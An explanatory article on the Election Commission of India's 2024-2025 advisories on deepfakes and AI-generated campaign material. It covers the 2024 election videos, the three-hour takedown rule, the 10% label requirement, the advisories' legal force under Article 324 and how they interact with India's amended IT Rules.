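# The Election Commission of India's advisories on deepfakes and AI-generated campaign material

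## Why did the Election Commission act on deepfakes in 2024?

The Election Commission of India is the constitutional body that runs India's national and state elections. Since May 2024 it has sent political parties a series of advisories on the use of artificial intelligence (AI) in campaigns. These are letters of instructions that are not backed by an act of Parliament or a statutory rule. The first, of 6 May 2024, told parties to take down deepfakes within three hours of notice. A deepfake is audio, video or an image made or altered with AI so that a real person seems to say or do something they did not. Two more advisories, in January and October 2025, told parties to label synthetic content, meaning any image, audio or video that AI has generated or significantly altered, whether or not it deceives anyone.

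Article 324 of India's Constitution gives the Commission superintendence, direction and control of elections to Parliament and the state legislatures. The largest is the election to the Lok Sabha, the lower house of Parliament, whose majority forms the national government. Voting takes place in phases, with different regions voting on different days. The 2024 election had seven phases, from 19 April to 1 June, with results on 4 June. Each state elects its legislative assembly on its own calendar, so the Commission seldom goes long without running an election.

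The Commission's Model Code of Conduct applies to parties, candidates and governments from the day the Commission announces an election until the election ends. Parliament never enacted the code. Much of it covers meetings, processions and the behaviour of ministers, but it also bars parties from criticising their opponents on the basis of unverified allegations or distortion, a rule that bears directly on deepfakes.

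### Online campaigning before AI

The Commission issued its first instructions on social media in October 2013, according to its training slides, *Social Media & Fakes News* (2024). Its *Handbook on Media Matters for CEOs & DEOs* (2024), a manual for state and district election officials, compiles the rules as they stood in February 2024, three months before the first advisory. Candidates must declare their social media accounts when they file nomination papers. The cost of online campaigning, including the wages of the people who run the accounts, counts towards election spending. The Model Code applies to what parties and candidates post, and political advertisements on websites and social media platforms need official approval before they run.

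That approval, called pre-certification, began in April 2004, when the Supreme Court, in a case involving the broadcaster Gemini TV, authorised the Commission to vet political advertisements on television and cable. The judges accepted that the Commission could not screen every advertisement itself and let it delegate the work to local officers. The Delhi High Court later quoted that passage in *Dhrone Diwan & Ors v. Election Commission Of India & Ors* (2025). The order was originally meant to last less than a month, but the Commission still relies on it and has extended pre-certification to cinemas, radio, electronic newspapers, bulk text messages and the internet, in most cases all year round.

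A party or candidate applies to a Media Certification and Monitoring Committee, a small panel that since February 2019 has included a social media expert. The application must arrive at least three days before the advertisement is due to run, with two copies and an attested transcript. The committee has two days to decide and can order cuts. An applicant who objects can appeal to a state-level committee, and after that only to the Supreme Court. The Commission's handbook lists broad grounds for refusal, including defamation, incitement to violence and even "any criticism by name of any person". If someone submitted a deepfake of a rival leader, it would have little chance of approval.

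But under the handbook, messages, comments, photos and videos on a blog or on someone's own social media account are not political advertisements, even when a party or candidate uploads them, so they need no approval. The exemption dates back to at least April 2014, when an election official in Kolkata explained it to reporters (NDTV, *Messages on blogs, social media not to be treated as political ads*, 2014). A committee therefore has to see a clip before a party runs it as a Facebook advertisement, but if the party uploads the clip to its own page instead, no official looks at it until somebody complains.

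The handbook is not quite consistent on how far the exemption goes. One paragraph exempts such posts from all the Commission's directions and guidelines, but a later answer applies the Model Code and the Commission's related instructions to everything parties and candidates post online. The exemption probably means only that posts don't need approval in advance, and the Commission must have read it that way when it wrote to parties about their posts in May 2024.

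The Commission still orders pre-certification of political advertisements. It did so before the Bihar assembly election (Election Commission of India, *Political Parties to get advertisements pre-certified by MCMC*, 2025) and again in March 2026 for the elections in Assam, Kerala, Tamil Nadu, West Bengal and Puducherry (News On AIR, *EC mandates pre certification of political ads on electronic and digital media*, 2026).

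For everything else online, the Commission depended on the platforms. On 20 March 2019, shortly before that year's Lok Sabha election, Facebook, WhatsApp, Twitter, Google, ShareChat and TikTok gave the Commission a Voluntary Code of Ethics through their trade body, the Internet and Mobile Association of India. The platforms promised to prioritise the Commission's complaints through a dedicated channel, make paid political advertising more transparent, and check that political advertisements had been pre-certified. That September, the association extended the code to all future elections. The Election Commission of India's *Voluntary Code of Ethics by Social Media Platforms* (2019) records that the platforms acted on 909 cases the Commission reported during the 2019 election, which is the only available measure of how the code worked in practice. The figure covers only material that officials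 noticed and reported, so it doesn't show how much false material circulated.

The complaint process was also slow by design. Local committees watched social media and reported violations to the state's chief electoral officer. That office reported them to designated officers at the Commission, who wrote to the platform. In its slides, the Commission tells state offices not to contact platforms directly.

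### The videos of spring 2024

Deepfakes had already appeared in an Indian election in February 2020. The day before Delhi voted for its assembly, videos circulated of Manoj Tiwari, a politician from Prime Minister Narendra Modi's Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), speaking English and a Haryana dialect. Tiwari had recorded only a Hindi version, and software had matched his lip movements to the speech in the other two. Archis Chowdhury (2024) noted in *The Problem With Wrongly Labelling Real Or Edited Videos As 'Deepfakes'*, an article for the fact-checking site BOOM, that the Commission had never officially commented on the episode. By February 2024 the parties were using the same tools to mock each other. The Indian National Congress, the main opposition party, put Modi's face and cloned voice into a music video about a thief, and the BJP answered with an AI video of the Congress leader Rahul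 Gandhi, according to *AI and Deepfakes Played a Big Role in India's Elections* in New Lines Magazine.

In March three digital rights groups, Access Now, the Internet Freedom Foundation and the Software Freedom Law Center, India, wrote to the Chief Election Commissioner together with 26 individuals. In their letter, SFLC.in's *Urgent need for intervention on generative AI and manipulated media content* (2024), they argued that Article 324 already gave the Commission the power to step in. They wanted the Commission to direct platforms to assess the risks they posed to the election, set up election task forces, and label AI-generated and manipulated media so that users could clearly distinguish it. They did not ask for rules on the parties, which became the Commission's eventual focus.

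The first of the four videos that later came up in court surfaced within weeks and appeared to show Rahul Gandhi announcing his resignation from Congress. BOOM traced the footage to the filing of his nomination papers in Wayanad, Kerala, and found that someone had added an AI clone of his voice. Its report, Hazel Gandhi's *AI Voice Clone Video Of Rahul Gandhi's Resignation Viral Online* (2024), appeared on 13 April, six days before voting began.

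Two clips then circulated in which the Bollywood stars Aamir Khan and Ranveer Singh seemed to attack Modi's record and ask for votes for Congress. The Khan clip ran 30 seconds and the Singh clip 41. BOOM found AI voice cloning in both, and Index on Censorship noted that Singh had praised Modi in the real footage. Khan filed a police case in Mumbai on 17 April against unnamed persons for impersonation and cheating, according to a Reuters report in The Star, *Deepfakes of Bollywood stars spark worries of AI meddling in India election* (2024). The clips drew more than half a million views in about a week, and a Congress spokesperson, Sujata Paul, shared the Singh clip with her 16,000 followers, according to Eastern Eye (2024). Reuters could not find out who had made either clip, according to its report in The Daily Star, *Deepfakes of Bollywood stars spark worries*.

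The fourth video caused the most political trouble. It appeared to show Amit Shah, the home minister, promising to end reservations (quotas in public jobs and education) for Scheduled Castes, Scheduled Tribes and Other Backward Classes. Alphonso (2024), in *Video Of Amit Shah Promising To Scrap SC/ST/OBC Reservation Is Doctored*, traced it to a 2023 campaign speech in Telangana in which Shah had promised to end reservations for Muslims. Someone had spliced the speech with ordinary editing software, so the video was not a deepfake. BJP leaders and several national news outlets still called it one, and Modi told a rally that AI had altered it.

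| Person shown | What the video seemed to show | How someone made it |
|---|---|---|
| Rahul Gandhi | Resigning from Congress | AI voice clone over real footage |
| Aamir Khan | Criticising Modi, backing Congress | AI voice clone |
| Ranveer Singh | Criticising Modi, backing Congress | AI voice clone over an interview praising Modi |
| Amit Shah | Promising to end caste and tribal quotas | Conventional splicing of a 2023 speech |

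The mislabelling matters because a rule that covered only AI would have missed the Shah video, and Chowdhury found that conventionally edited fakes still made up most of the misinformation online. Party officials could also dismiss real footage by calling it a deepfake. When a BJP candidate, Dinesh Lal Yadav, appeared in an awkward clip about unemployment, the head of the party's IT cell called it a deepfake. BOOM obtained the original footage from the reporter who shot it and found that someone had reordered the remarks without changing their meaning.

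At the end of April, about a week before the advisory, a BJP delegation led by Ashwini Vaishnaw went to the Commission to demand urgent measures against deepfakes, according to BOOM's *ECI Cracks Down On Deepfakes, Sets 3-Hour Deadline For Fake Content Removal*. By then, both the governing party and its critics in civil society had asked for action. As of 30 April, after two phases of voting, the Commission had made no public statement about AI disinformation in the election.

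### The Delhi High Court's order of 2 May

Lawyers Voice, a lawyers' organisation, petitioned the Delhi High Court on 1 May. It asked the court to make the Commission write guidelines on deepfakes, and to make platforms remove and block deepfakes of candidates and public figures until the results were out. According to The Tribune (2024), it complained mainly that a response took between 24 and 48 hours, by which time the damage was done. At the hearing the next day, its counsel, Jayant Mehta, added that the 24 hours the law allowed for acting on infringing content was too long, and that the Commission should tell platforms to stop copies from reappearing.

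The Commission's lawyer replied that the videos of Shah, Gandhi, Khan and Singh were already down, that there were criminal complaints, and that the accounts that posted them no longer worked. According to Bar and Bench's *Delhi High Court "trusts ECI to act" on deepfake videos*, the judges remarked that accounts that repeatedly posted fakes should face action and be publicly named, but they did not order either.

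On the main request, Acting Chief Justice Manmohan and Justice Manmeet PS Arora declined to make policy during an election. They said such matters should be dealt with before the vote and that a court could not step in so late. NDTV (2024) reported that the bench told the petitioners, "You'll have to live with it." The judges were also less alarmed than the petitioners. They thought people had always spread rumours about politicians and only the method had changed. Mehta replied that deepfakes were more vicious and spread faster.

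Mehta had also proposed closing the gap left by the exemption for posts, by certifying political content on social media the way committees certify advertisements. The bench found this impractical, as Greater Kashmir reported in *Delhi High Court declines to interfere in deepfake video circulation case*. It reasoned that politicians talk to people in the street and give impromptu speeches, and that it would make no sense for them to ask the Commission's permission each time. That comparison suits a phone video of a street-corner speech, but works less well for a produced clip with a cloned voice, which its maker had time to prepare and could in principle have submitted. The volume of posts is a better argument for the court's conclusion. The Supreme Court had thought in 2004 that television advertisements alone were too many for the Commission to screen. Candidates' posts would be far more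 numerous, and each would face a two-day wait.

The court instead sent the matter to the Commission. Lawyers Voice was to submit a formal representation, and the Commission was to decide on it by 6 May, a date its own lawyer had offered. The judges trusted the Commission because it is a constitutional body responsible for elections, and they thought it would be improper to interfere with its jurisdiction during a vote. They did not examine how it had handled deepfakes so far, and they required a decision by the deadline without specifying what it should be.

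The Election Commission of India issued its advisory on the last permitted day. Its press note, *ECI directs responsible and ethical use of social media platforms* (2024), gave violations by parties and their representatives as the reason and mentioned neither the petition nor the court. The timing suggests the deadline mattered anyway. The advisory covered patently false or misleading information as well as deepfakes, so it applied to spliced videos like the one of Shah. Its three-hour limit for parties matched the time the Commission's handbook already gave officials for a first response to fake news.

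The Commission issued its advisory the day before the third phase of voting, and the criticism that it acted late is hard to rebut. Lawyers Voice had made that criticism in the petition, arguing that five of seven phases were still to come and that the Commission's failure to deal with deepfakes was harming more than 300 constituencies. The Commission had received the civil society letter in March, and 23 days had passed since BOOM exposed the Gandhi voice clone. In its defence, the Commission had been getting individual videos removed, and there was a reasonable case against haste. Prateek Waghre of the Internet Freedom Foundation, which had signed the March letter, told Chowdhury that lawmakers should work out what existing law failed to cover before rushing into new regulation. But the Commission presented its advisory as a reminder of existing law, with directions based on it, so it needed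 no new legislation and could have been sent to parties before voting began.

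## What do the advisories require?

The Commission sent its letter of 6 May 2024 to the heads of all recognised national and state parties. TaxGuru (2024), an Indian tax and law website, published it in full. In the letter, unlike the press note, the Commission cites the Delhi High Court's directions as a reason for writing. It then lists existing laws, including those against forgery and identity theft, and gives parties nine instructions.

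### May 2024: deepfakes and the three-hour limit

Parties must not use social media to spread information that is "patently false, untrue or misleading in nature", or to impersonate anyone. The ban covers synthetic content that reasonably appears authentic and "dishonestly or fraudulently" deceives the people who receive it. This rule therefore allows parties to use AI in their campaigns as long as they don't deceive anyone. Parties also must not post content that degrades women, uses children in campaigning or portrays harm to animals, whether or not it was made with AI.

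Parties must not allow their own handles to publish deepfakes "which violate the provisions of extant rules and regulations". The ban therefore doesn't cover every deepfake, and a party has to look up the other rules to find out whether a particular one is allowed.

A party that learns of such a deepfake must take the post down immediately, and within three hours at most. It must also identify and warn the person in the party who was responsible. The Commission didn't require parties to give it the person's name, or to tell people who had already watched the video that it was fake.

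Parties must also report unlawful information, and fake accounts that resemble their own, to the platform concerned. If the platform leaves the material up, the party must take the matter to the Grievance Appellate Committee, a government-appointed panel that hears users' appeals against platforms' decisions.

The letter and the press note differ slightly on the three-hour deadline. In the letter, it applies to deepfake audio and video, but in the press note it applies to "any such content", after a list that also includes false information and posts derogatory to women. A party that posted a conventional fake, such as the spliced Amit Shah video, broke the rules under either version, but under the letter's wording it had no three-hour deadline. The narrower version is probably correct, because the letter is the actual instruction and the press note only summarizes it.

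Local officials may not have known about the three-hour deadline. The Election Commission of India's August 2024 training slides for the officers who run constituency elections summarise the bans and the duty to report fake accounts, but they omit the deadline and the internal warning. An officer would find those only by following the link to the full letter.

### January 2025: labels and disclaimers

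The May letter dealt with deception and applied only while the Model Code was in force. On 16 January 2025, before Delhi's assembly election, the Commission wrote to parties, their leaders, candidates and star campaigners (prominent speakers a party nominates for its campaign) about AI material that might not deceive anyone. Deccan Chronicle's *ECI asks parties to adhere to advisory on labeling synthetic, AI content* reproduced most of the letter.

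The Commission told political parties to label any image, video, audio "or other materials" that AI has generated or significantly altered, with a notation such as "AI-Generated", "Digitally Enhanced" or "Synthetic Content". Parties should also put a disclaimer in any advertisement or promotional material that uses synthetic content, whether it appears online or elsewhere, including on posters and television. "Other materials" is broad enough to include a leaflet drafted by a chatbot, although the Commission was probably thinking of pictures and sound.

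The labels had to be "prominent and easily discernible", but the Commission set no minimum size, so a party could argue that small grey type in a corner was enough. The Commission repeated the labelling instruction before the Bihar assembly election, in a press note of 9 October 2025 titled *ECI directs political parties to adhere to MCC and relevant guidelines*, and promised to keep a strict watch on social media.

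### October 2025: a measurable standard

Fifteen days later, on 24 October 2025, the Commission issued an advisory that replaced "prominent" with a number. Two days earlier, the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology had published draft amendments to the IT Rules, which bind online platforms. Joy (2025) pointed out in *Contaminating level-playing field* that some provisions of the two were similar. Storyboard18 reported in *ECI cracks down on Deepfakes, mandates labeling of AI generated election campaign* (2025) that the advisory covers parties, candidates and campaign representatives, and that the Commission was sending copies to the chief electoral officer of every state.

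Any AI-generated or AI-altered image, audio or video that they use for campaigning must now carry a "clear, prominent, and legible label". On visual material the label must cover at least 10% of the visible display area. In audio it must take up the first 10% of the running time. On video it belongs at the top of the screen. (Joy and Lokmat Times both quote the phrase as "top hand" of the screen. NDTV's *Poll Body Directs Parties To Declare AI-Generated, Synthetic Content* has "top band", which is surely what the Commission meant.)

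The content must also "prominently disclose" the name of the entity responsible for generating it, in the caption or in the metadata. Metadata is information stored inside a file that most viewers never see, so a name there could help an investigator but is hard to call prominent. The entity that generated the content may also not be the one that ordered it, so a party could perhaps comply by naming its advertising agency.

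Parties must keep internal records of all AI-generated campaign material, including creator details and timestamps, and show them to the Commission on request. This could be the most useful clause for enforcement, because a finished clip seldom shows who made it, as Reuters found with the Bollywood videos of 2024. But the clause depends on parties keeping honest records of material they might prefer to hide, and it gives voters and journalists no right to see the records.

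The advisory also bars those it covers from publishing or forwarding unlawful content that misrepresents a person's identity, appearance or voice without consent, in a way reasonably likely to mislead voters. The three-hour limit also applies to material on official party handles, but here it starts when someone notices or reports the material. Parties can still take unresolved complaints to the Grievance Appellate Committee, according to *ECI's AI Warning*.

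| Advisory | What it added | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| 6 May 2024 | Ban on false information and deceptive deepfakes; removal within three hours; internal warning; reports to platforms | While the Model Code is in force |
| 16 January 2025 | Labels on AI material; disclaimers in advertisements and promotional content | During election campaigns, with no dates set |
| 24 October 2025 | Minimum size and position for labels; name of the responsible entity; consent for misleading use of a likeness; internal records | At all general and bye-elections until further orders |

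Business Today's *ECI mandates clear labelling of AI-generated content in political campaigns* (2025) reported that the October advisory took effect immediately and stays in force "until further orders". The Commission counts a state's regular assembly election as a general election, so the advisory didn't lapse after Bihar. Nanjappa's *Deepfake threat looms over 2027 assembly polls; agencies flag UP, Punjab, Manipur* (2026) listed seven states due to vote in 2027, including Uttar Pradesh, Gujarat and Punjab. The advisory will apply in those states too unless the Commission withdraws or replaces it.

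### What a 10% label looks like

On a vertical phone video 1080 pixels wide and 1920 pixels high, a label that covers a tenth of the area and runs across the full width must be 192 pixels high. On a horizontal video of 1920 by 1080 pixels, it must be 108 pixels high. For a still image, the advisory sets the label's size but not its position, so on a picture with the same dimensions, a square of about 456 pixels a side would also meet the requirement.

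That is a large label, and anyone with a screenshot can check its size, whereas nobody could check whether a label was "prominent". But the number applies only to the label's area, so a party could fill most of a 192-pixel band with plain colour and set the words in small letters, as long as they were legible.

The labelling rule is harder to apply to audio, where the label must cover the first 10% of the clip. In a 40-second voice message, that is four seconds. Saying "AI-generated" takes about one second, and the advisory doesn't explain whether the party should repeat the words, add a longer explanation or leave the rest silent. In a 30-minute recorded speech, the announcement would have to fill three minutes, which no campaign is likely to do. The label is also easy to remove by cutting the first four seconds from the voice message. Removing the label band from a vertical video 1,920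 pixels tall isn't much harder, since cropping out its 192 rows leaves nine tenths of the picture.

### The Annadurai video

During the 2026 campaign in Tamil Nadu, an AI video circulated online in which C. N. Annadurai, who died in 1969, seemed to urge people to back the Tamilaga Vettri Kazhagam (TVK). That party did not exist until more than 50 years after his death. Annadurai had founded another party, the Dravida Munnetra Kazhagam (DMK), and was chief minister of Madras State, now Tamil Nadu, from 1967.

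Suppose the TVK itself had posted the video. The labelling clauses would be easy to apply. The party would need a band across the top tenth of the screen, a name in the caption or metadata and an entry in its records. Consent would be harder, because Annadurai can't give it and the likeness clause doesn't mention the dead or anyone who could consent for them. His family might have a claim to decide, and so might the DMK, which would presumably refuse. In 2024 the DMK circulated an AI video of its own former leader M. Karunanidhi, who had died in 2018. His son M. K. Stalin led the party by then, so it would hardly have mattered whether the family or the party had the right to decide.

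The video is not necessarily banned, even if nobody can consent on Annadurai's behalf, because the likeness clause covers only content that is both unlawful and reasonably likely to mislead voters. A proper label would probably be enough to avoid a ban, since a band across a tenth of the screen makes it hard to argue that viewers took the footage for real, and many people in Tamil Nadu must know that Annadurai died long ago.

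There is a decent argument that a labelled video of Annadurai endorsing the TVK still breaks the Commission's May 2024 ban on misleading information. The label discloses that the picture is artificial, but the endorsement is also false, because Annadurai could have had no opinion of the TVK. The ban still stands, and the Commission repeated in October that parties must follow its earlier advisories. The TVK could reply that voters understand such a video as theatre. Brazil's Superior Electoral Court avoided this dispute in a February 2024 resolution by banning synthetic audio and video that alters the voice or image of a living, dead or fictitious person to help or harm a candidate, even if the person consented.

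### What the wording leaves open

It is not clear when the three hours begin. In the May letter, they begin when a deepfake comes "to the notice of political parties". The press note uses the phrase "bringing it to their notice", which suggests that someone else has to tell the party. If the party's own official handle posted the deepfake, whoever posted it presumably already knew what was in it, and Officers Pulse, a site for civil service exam candidates, pointed out that waiting for notice is odd in that case.

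The October wording, "noticed or reported", is broader, but it doesn't specify who can make a report or where to send it. This can leave the three-hour deadline uncertain by several hours, which matters for a video posted on the eve of voting. Suppose a party's account posts a deepfake at midnight, a member of the public objects in a reply at 1 am, a fact-checker exposes the video at 6 am, and the Commission writes to the party at 10 am. If the party knew from the start, the deadline was 3 am. Otherwise, it could be 4 am, 9 am or 1 pm.

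As Joy quotes it, the removal clause covers "any instance" of an AI-generated or AI-altered image, audio or video on an official party handle. Read literally, it would require parties to delete even correctly labelled material, which would make labelling pointless. Storyboard18 must be right to read the clause as covering content that breaks the advisory or misleads people.

In January the Commission limited the labelling duty to material that AI had "significantly altered", but it did not define the phrase or give an example. The October clause drops "significantly" and covers anything "AI-altered". On its face, that includes a candidate's portrait after a phone has smoothed the skin, or a speech after software has removed the traffic noise. It would also include a leader's real speech dubbed into another language with matching lip movements, like Manoj Tiwari's in 2020, where voters would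 learn something from a label. Conventional editing needs no label, however drastic it is, so the Shah video would not have needed one.

The Commission offers "AI-Generated", "Digitally Enhanced" and "Synthetic Content" as if they were interchangeable, and doesn't explain which label belongs to which kind of change. A party could mark an invented speech as "Digitally Enhanced", which most people would take to mean real footage with improved picture quality. All three labels are in English, and the clause doesn't require a translation for viewers who read only Hindi or Tamil.

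The advisory specifies the size and position of the band on a video, but not how long it must stay up. The sensible interpretation is that it stays up throughout, since people often start watching in the middle or share a short extract. But the limit for audio is explicitly the first 10%, and a party could claim the same for video and show the band for three seconds of a 30-second clip. The advisory also doesn't make clear whether a clip that puts a cloned voice over real footage, such as the fake resignation of Rahul Gandhi, needs a visible band, a spoken announcement or both.

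None of the advisories mentions satire. The bans on deception probably don't cover obvious jokes, because the May letter concerns content that appears authentic and the October likeness clause concerns content likely to mislead. The labelling duty applies even when content is neither, so a party's cartoonish AI campaign video of a rival would need the same 10% band as a realistic forgery. This uniform rule is defensible because a label seldom ruins a joke and officials don't have to decide what is funny.

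But labelling a joke doesn't settle whether a party may publish it. Two days before the January advisory, the police opened a case against the Aam Aadmi Party, which then governed Delhi, over a spoof that put Shah's face on a character from an old Bollywood film. According to Outlook Business' *EC Calls for 'Responsible Use of AI' in Delhi Election Campaigns*, the complaint described the material as defamatory and misleading. Neither labelling advisory addresses whether a label would have protected the party.

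### Supporters and anonymous accounts

The removal duty covers only official handles, meaning accounts run in the name of a party, candidate or officeholder. The October wording, "official party handles", may be narrower still. It is doubtful whether official handles include a spokesperson's personal account, such as the one Sujata Paul of Congress used to share the fake Ranveer Singh clip. The May letter required parties to warn the person responsible, so Congress might have had to warn her, but the instruction to take down posts seems meant for accounts the party controls.

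The advisories largely don't cover ordinary supporters and anonymous accounts. The Commission addressed its letters to parties, and a supporter who makes a deepfake is not a party and usually not a campaign representative. A party can therefore easily avoid the rules by letting friendly accounts post a video instead of posting it on its own page. It would still break the advisory if it had ordered the video, but somebody would have to prove the connection, and the party's internal records are unlikely to help if it disowns the video.

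The duty to report unlawful content also covers other people's posts. A party has good reason to report an account that impersonates it, but very little reason to report a deepfake that damages its opponent. The advisories are even harder to enforce in private messages. The October ban on misleading likenesses includes forwarding, so it can apply to a party worker on WhatsApp, but the removal clause depends on the post being on a public handle, where someone can find it. The Commission has to rely on platforms for everything outside the parties' control. Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content* (2026) describes how platforms' own labelling and removal duties under the IT Rules grew in February 2026.

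### Do labels change what viewers believe?

The Commission expects correct labelling to produce "informed voters", and experiments from elsewhere give that some support. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) reports two survey experiments in which 7,579 Americans saw misleading AI-generated images. Some labels described how the image was made, and others warned that it could mislead. Every label reduced belief in the claim that accompanied the image. Labels that only disclosed the use of AI, which is the kind India requires, did little to change whether people said they would engage with the post. A labelled fake may therefore convince fewer people but still spread about as widely.

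Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky (2026) report a less encouraging result in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*. In three experiments, with 175, 275 and 223 participants, they showed people a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime or a moral transgression. Some participants first read a warning that the video was fake. Most people still relied on the confession when they judged the person's guilt, including participants who said they believed the warning. The samples were small, and the researchers could not rule out other explanations for the video's influence. But their warning was blunter than anything the Commission requires, and judging a stranger's guilt is fairly similar to judging a candidate after watching a video of them.

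Neither study used Indian campaign material, and there appears to be no published experiment that tests the Commission's 10% label on Indian voters. The Commission published no such test when it chose the figure. A simple experiment would show viewers the same clip with no label, with a band marked "AI-Generated" and with a band marked "Digitally Enhanced", in their own language, and then ask them about the candidate.

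## Are the advisories legally binding?

The advisories probably bind recognised parties, but a party that omits a label faces no fixed penalty. No court appears to have ruled on either point. The Commission issued the October 2025 advisory under Article 324 of the Constitution, so its legal force depends mainly on how much that article lets the Commission order on its own authority. The Supreme Court considered that question in two older cases, one about a riot and one about voting machines.

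### What Article 324 allows

In *Mohinder Singh Gill & Anr. vs. The Chief Election Commissioner* (1977), the Supreme Court of India held that Article 324 "operates in areas left unoccupied by legislation", so the Commission can act where Parliament has made no law. The Commission must still obey any valid election law that exists, and it must act fairly, which normally means hearing a candidate before making an order that harms them. The case arose that year after a mob broke up the count in a parliamentary constituency and destroyed ballot papers and boxes. The Commission cancelled the poll and ordered the whole constituency to vote again, and a candidate who said he had all but won went to court.

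The Commission exceeded its powers in Kerala in May 1982, when it used electronic voting machines at 50 polling stations in one constituency after the central government had refused to approve them. The Commission's lawyer argued that Article 324 was a code in itself and gave it full authority over the conduct of elections. In *A. C. Jose vs Sivan Pillai & Ors* (Fazalali, 1984), the Supreme Court rejected that argument because the existing rules prescribed ballot papers and the Commission's powers "supplement rather than supplant the law". The court set aside the votes from the 50 stations and ordered a new poll there.

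India's election statutes contain nothing about AI labels, so the 10% rule fills a gap and doesn't contradict any of them. A party could still challenge the rule by citing another passage from the 1984 judgment, in which the court said the Commission must not take on "a purely legislative activity". A standing rule that sets a percentage for every party at every future election looks a lot like legislation. But the same judgment left the Commission free to make orders on the conduct of elections where no statute applies, and the 1977 judges had described the Commission's functions as "marginally even judicative or legislative".

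Disclosure rules also have a precedent. In *Union of India v. Association for Democratic Reforms* (2002), the Supreme Court told the Commission to use Article 324 to make candidates disclose their criminal records and assets, which no statute then required. Labelling AI-generated material is a much smaller demand, so the advisory would probably survive a challenge.

The Delhi High Court gave the broadest recent description of the Commission's power in *Dhrone Diwan & Ors v. Election Commission Of India & Ors*, decided on 29 January 2025, 13 days after the first labelling advisory. Young lawyers had complained about malicious recorded calls in the Delhi campaign. The judges said the Constitution had vested the Commission "almost with plenary powers" to ensure free and fair elections, and that it had a duty to act proactively against such messages. The petitioners had also asked for penalties,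 including derecognition, but the judges imposed none and left the matter to the Commission's own inquiry. They didn't discuss the advisory or the two Supreme Court judgments, so their remark helps the Commission but doesn't settle much.

A party would find it hard to contest an order during a campaign. The Constitution bars courts from hearing challenges to an election until it is over, except through an election petition, and the 1977 judgment extended that bar to the steps the Commission takes to complete the election. A party that objected to deleting a video would probably have to delete it first and challenge the order later.

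### What can happen to a party that ignores them

None of the three advisories sets a penalty for a missing label. In its May 2024 press note, the Election Commission of India listed the laws that already applied to deepfakes, including the penal code. Those laws mostly punish deception, but a party can omit a label without deceiving anyone. To enforce labelling, the Commission therefore has to rely on powers that it or Parliament created for other purposes.

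| Consequence | Who must act | What they must establish | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censure or a short campaigning ban | The Commission | A breach of the Model Code or related instructions | Usually days |
| Suspension or loss of recognition | The Commission | A recognised party's failure or refusal to follow the Model Code or a lawful direction | No deadline; the party must first get a chance to reply |
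| Loss of a seat | A candidate or voter petitions; a High Court decides | A false statement about a candidate, which the publisher did not believe | 45 days to file, then often more than a year |
| Criminal conviction | Police, prosecutors and a court | Every element of an offence, beyond reasonable doubt | Often years |

Censure is the quickest penalty. The Commission sends a notice, considers the reply and can then reprimand the person or bar them from campaigning. In April 2019, after the Supreme Court had questioned its inaction, it barred Yogi Adityanath, the BJP chief minister of Uttar Pradesh, for 72 hours and Mayawati, a rival party leader, for 48 hours over their speeches. It could do the same over a deepfake. A three-day ban shortly before a vote would hurt a prominent speaker, but it would matter much less to the anonymous employee who runs a party's Instagram account.

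Paragraph 16A of the Election Symbols (Reservation and Allotment) Order, 1968, is the best evidence that the advisories legally bind parties. It allows the Commission to suspend or withdraw a party's recognition if the party fails or refuses to observe the Model Code or follow the Commission's "lawful directions and instructions". An advisory issued under Article 324 seems to fit that description. Recognition matters because it reserves a party's symbol, which many voters look for on the voting machine.

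The Commission has used the paragraph at least once, in 2015, when it suspended the recognition of the National People's Party for failing to file its election accounts. It appears never to have used it over campaign content. Derecognising the BJP or Congress over an unlabelled video would be so disproportionate that neither party has much reason to worry about it. The Tamilaga Vettri Kazhagam had not fought an election before 2026, so it had no recognition to lose when the Annadurai video appeared.

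An election petition can unseat a winner over a false statement, but only over certain kinds. Section 123(4) of the Representation of the People Act, 1951, the main election statute, covers false statements of fact about a candidate's personal character, conduct, candidature or withdrawal. The statement must be reasonably calculated to harm the candidate's chances, and the petitioner must link it to the winner, usually by proving that the winner consented to it. Courts require proof close to the criminal standard. A cloned voice announcing a rival's withdrawal would fit the section well. The Amit Shah video fits poorly because it misrepresented a policy, and an unlabelled but flattering video of a party's own leader doesn't fit at all.

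Petitions are also slow. High Courts must by law try to finish within six months, and in the Kerala case the High Court ruled in October 1982, five months after the vote, but the Supreme Court did not decide the case until March 1984. That dispute was about the meaning of the law and did not require anyone to trace the maker of an anonymous video, as a deepfake case might.

A criminal case requires someone to complain to the police, who can then register a first information report (FIR), which opens the case. The likely charges are forgery and, under the Information Technology Act, cheating by impersonation, which carries up to three years in prison. The offence of publishing a false statement about a candidate's character carries only a fine. Leaving off a label isn't a crime in itself, though it might help show that someone meant to deceive.

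Paid advertisements are the exception. Under the Supreme Court's 2004 order on pre-certification, a committee's decisions are binding, and an advertiser has 24 hours to make the changes the committee demands. A committee could therefore refuse an AI advertisement until the party adds the label. Ordinary posts need no approval, so committees can't require labels on them this way.

The statutory silence period is of little help online because section 126 of the 1951 Act doesn't mention social media. It bans displaying election matter by "cinematograph, television or other similar apparatus" in the 48 hours before voting ends. In January 2019 a committee set up by the Commission recommended extending the ban to print and digital media, but Parliament has not done so.

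### Platforms and the lost 10%

The IT Rules are delegated legislation and bind platforms directly. The amendments of 10 February 2026, in force since 20 February, define "synthetically generated information" as audio, visual or audiovisual material created or altered by computer so that it seems authentic and the people or events in it seem real. According to Hogan Lovells, the definition excludes good-faith editing, such as noise reduction and colour adjustment, and translation that doesn't alter the substance.

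The rules cover less than the Commission's wording does. On a literal reading, the October advisory requires a label on a candidate's speech if traffic noise has been removed from it, but the rules do not. The rules also don't cover an obviously artificial cartoon of a rival, because nobody would take it for real footage, but a party still has to label it under the advisory.

Companies that offer AI generation tools must prominently label lawful synthetic material and embed permanent metadata, including an identifier that links the file to the company's system. Platforms with more than five million registered users in India must also make uploaders declare whether their material is synthetic, and must check the declaration by technical means and display a label. These rules fill part of the gap that the advisories leave around supporters and anonymous accounts. For example, a supporter who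 posts a deepfake on Instagram has no obligation to the Commission under the advisories, but must tell Instagram whether the material is synthetic.

The platforms' three-hour limit is separate from the parties' limit in the advisories. A party has to remove material from its own official handles once someone notices or reports it. A platform has to remove anyone's unlawful post, but its three hours start only when it receives a court order or a notice from an authorised government body, not when a voter complains or a fact-checker publishes an article. The platforms' limit was previously 36 hours. A platform that misses the deadline risks losing its safe harbour, the legal immunity for what users post, while a party risks only the uncertain consequences described above.

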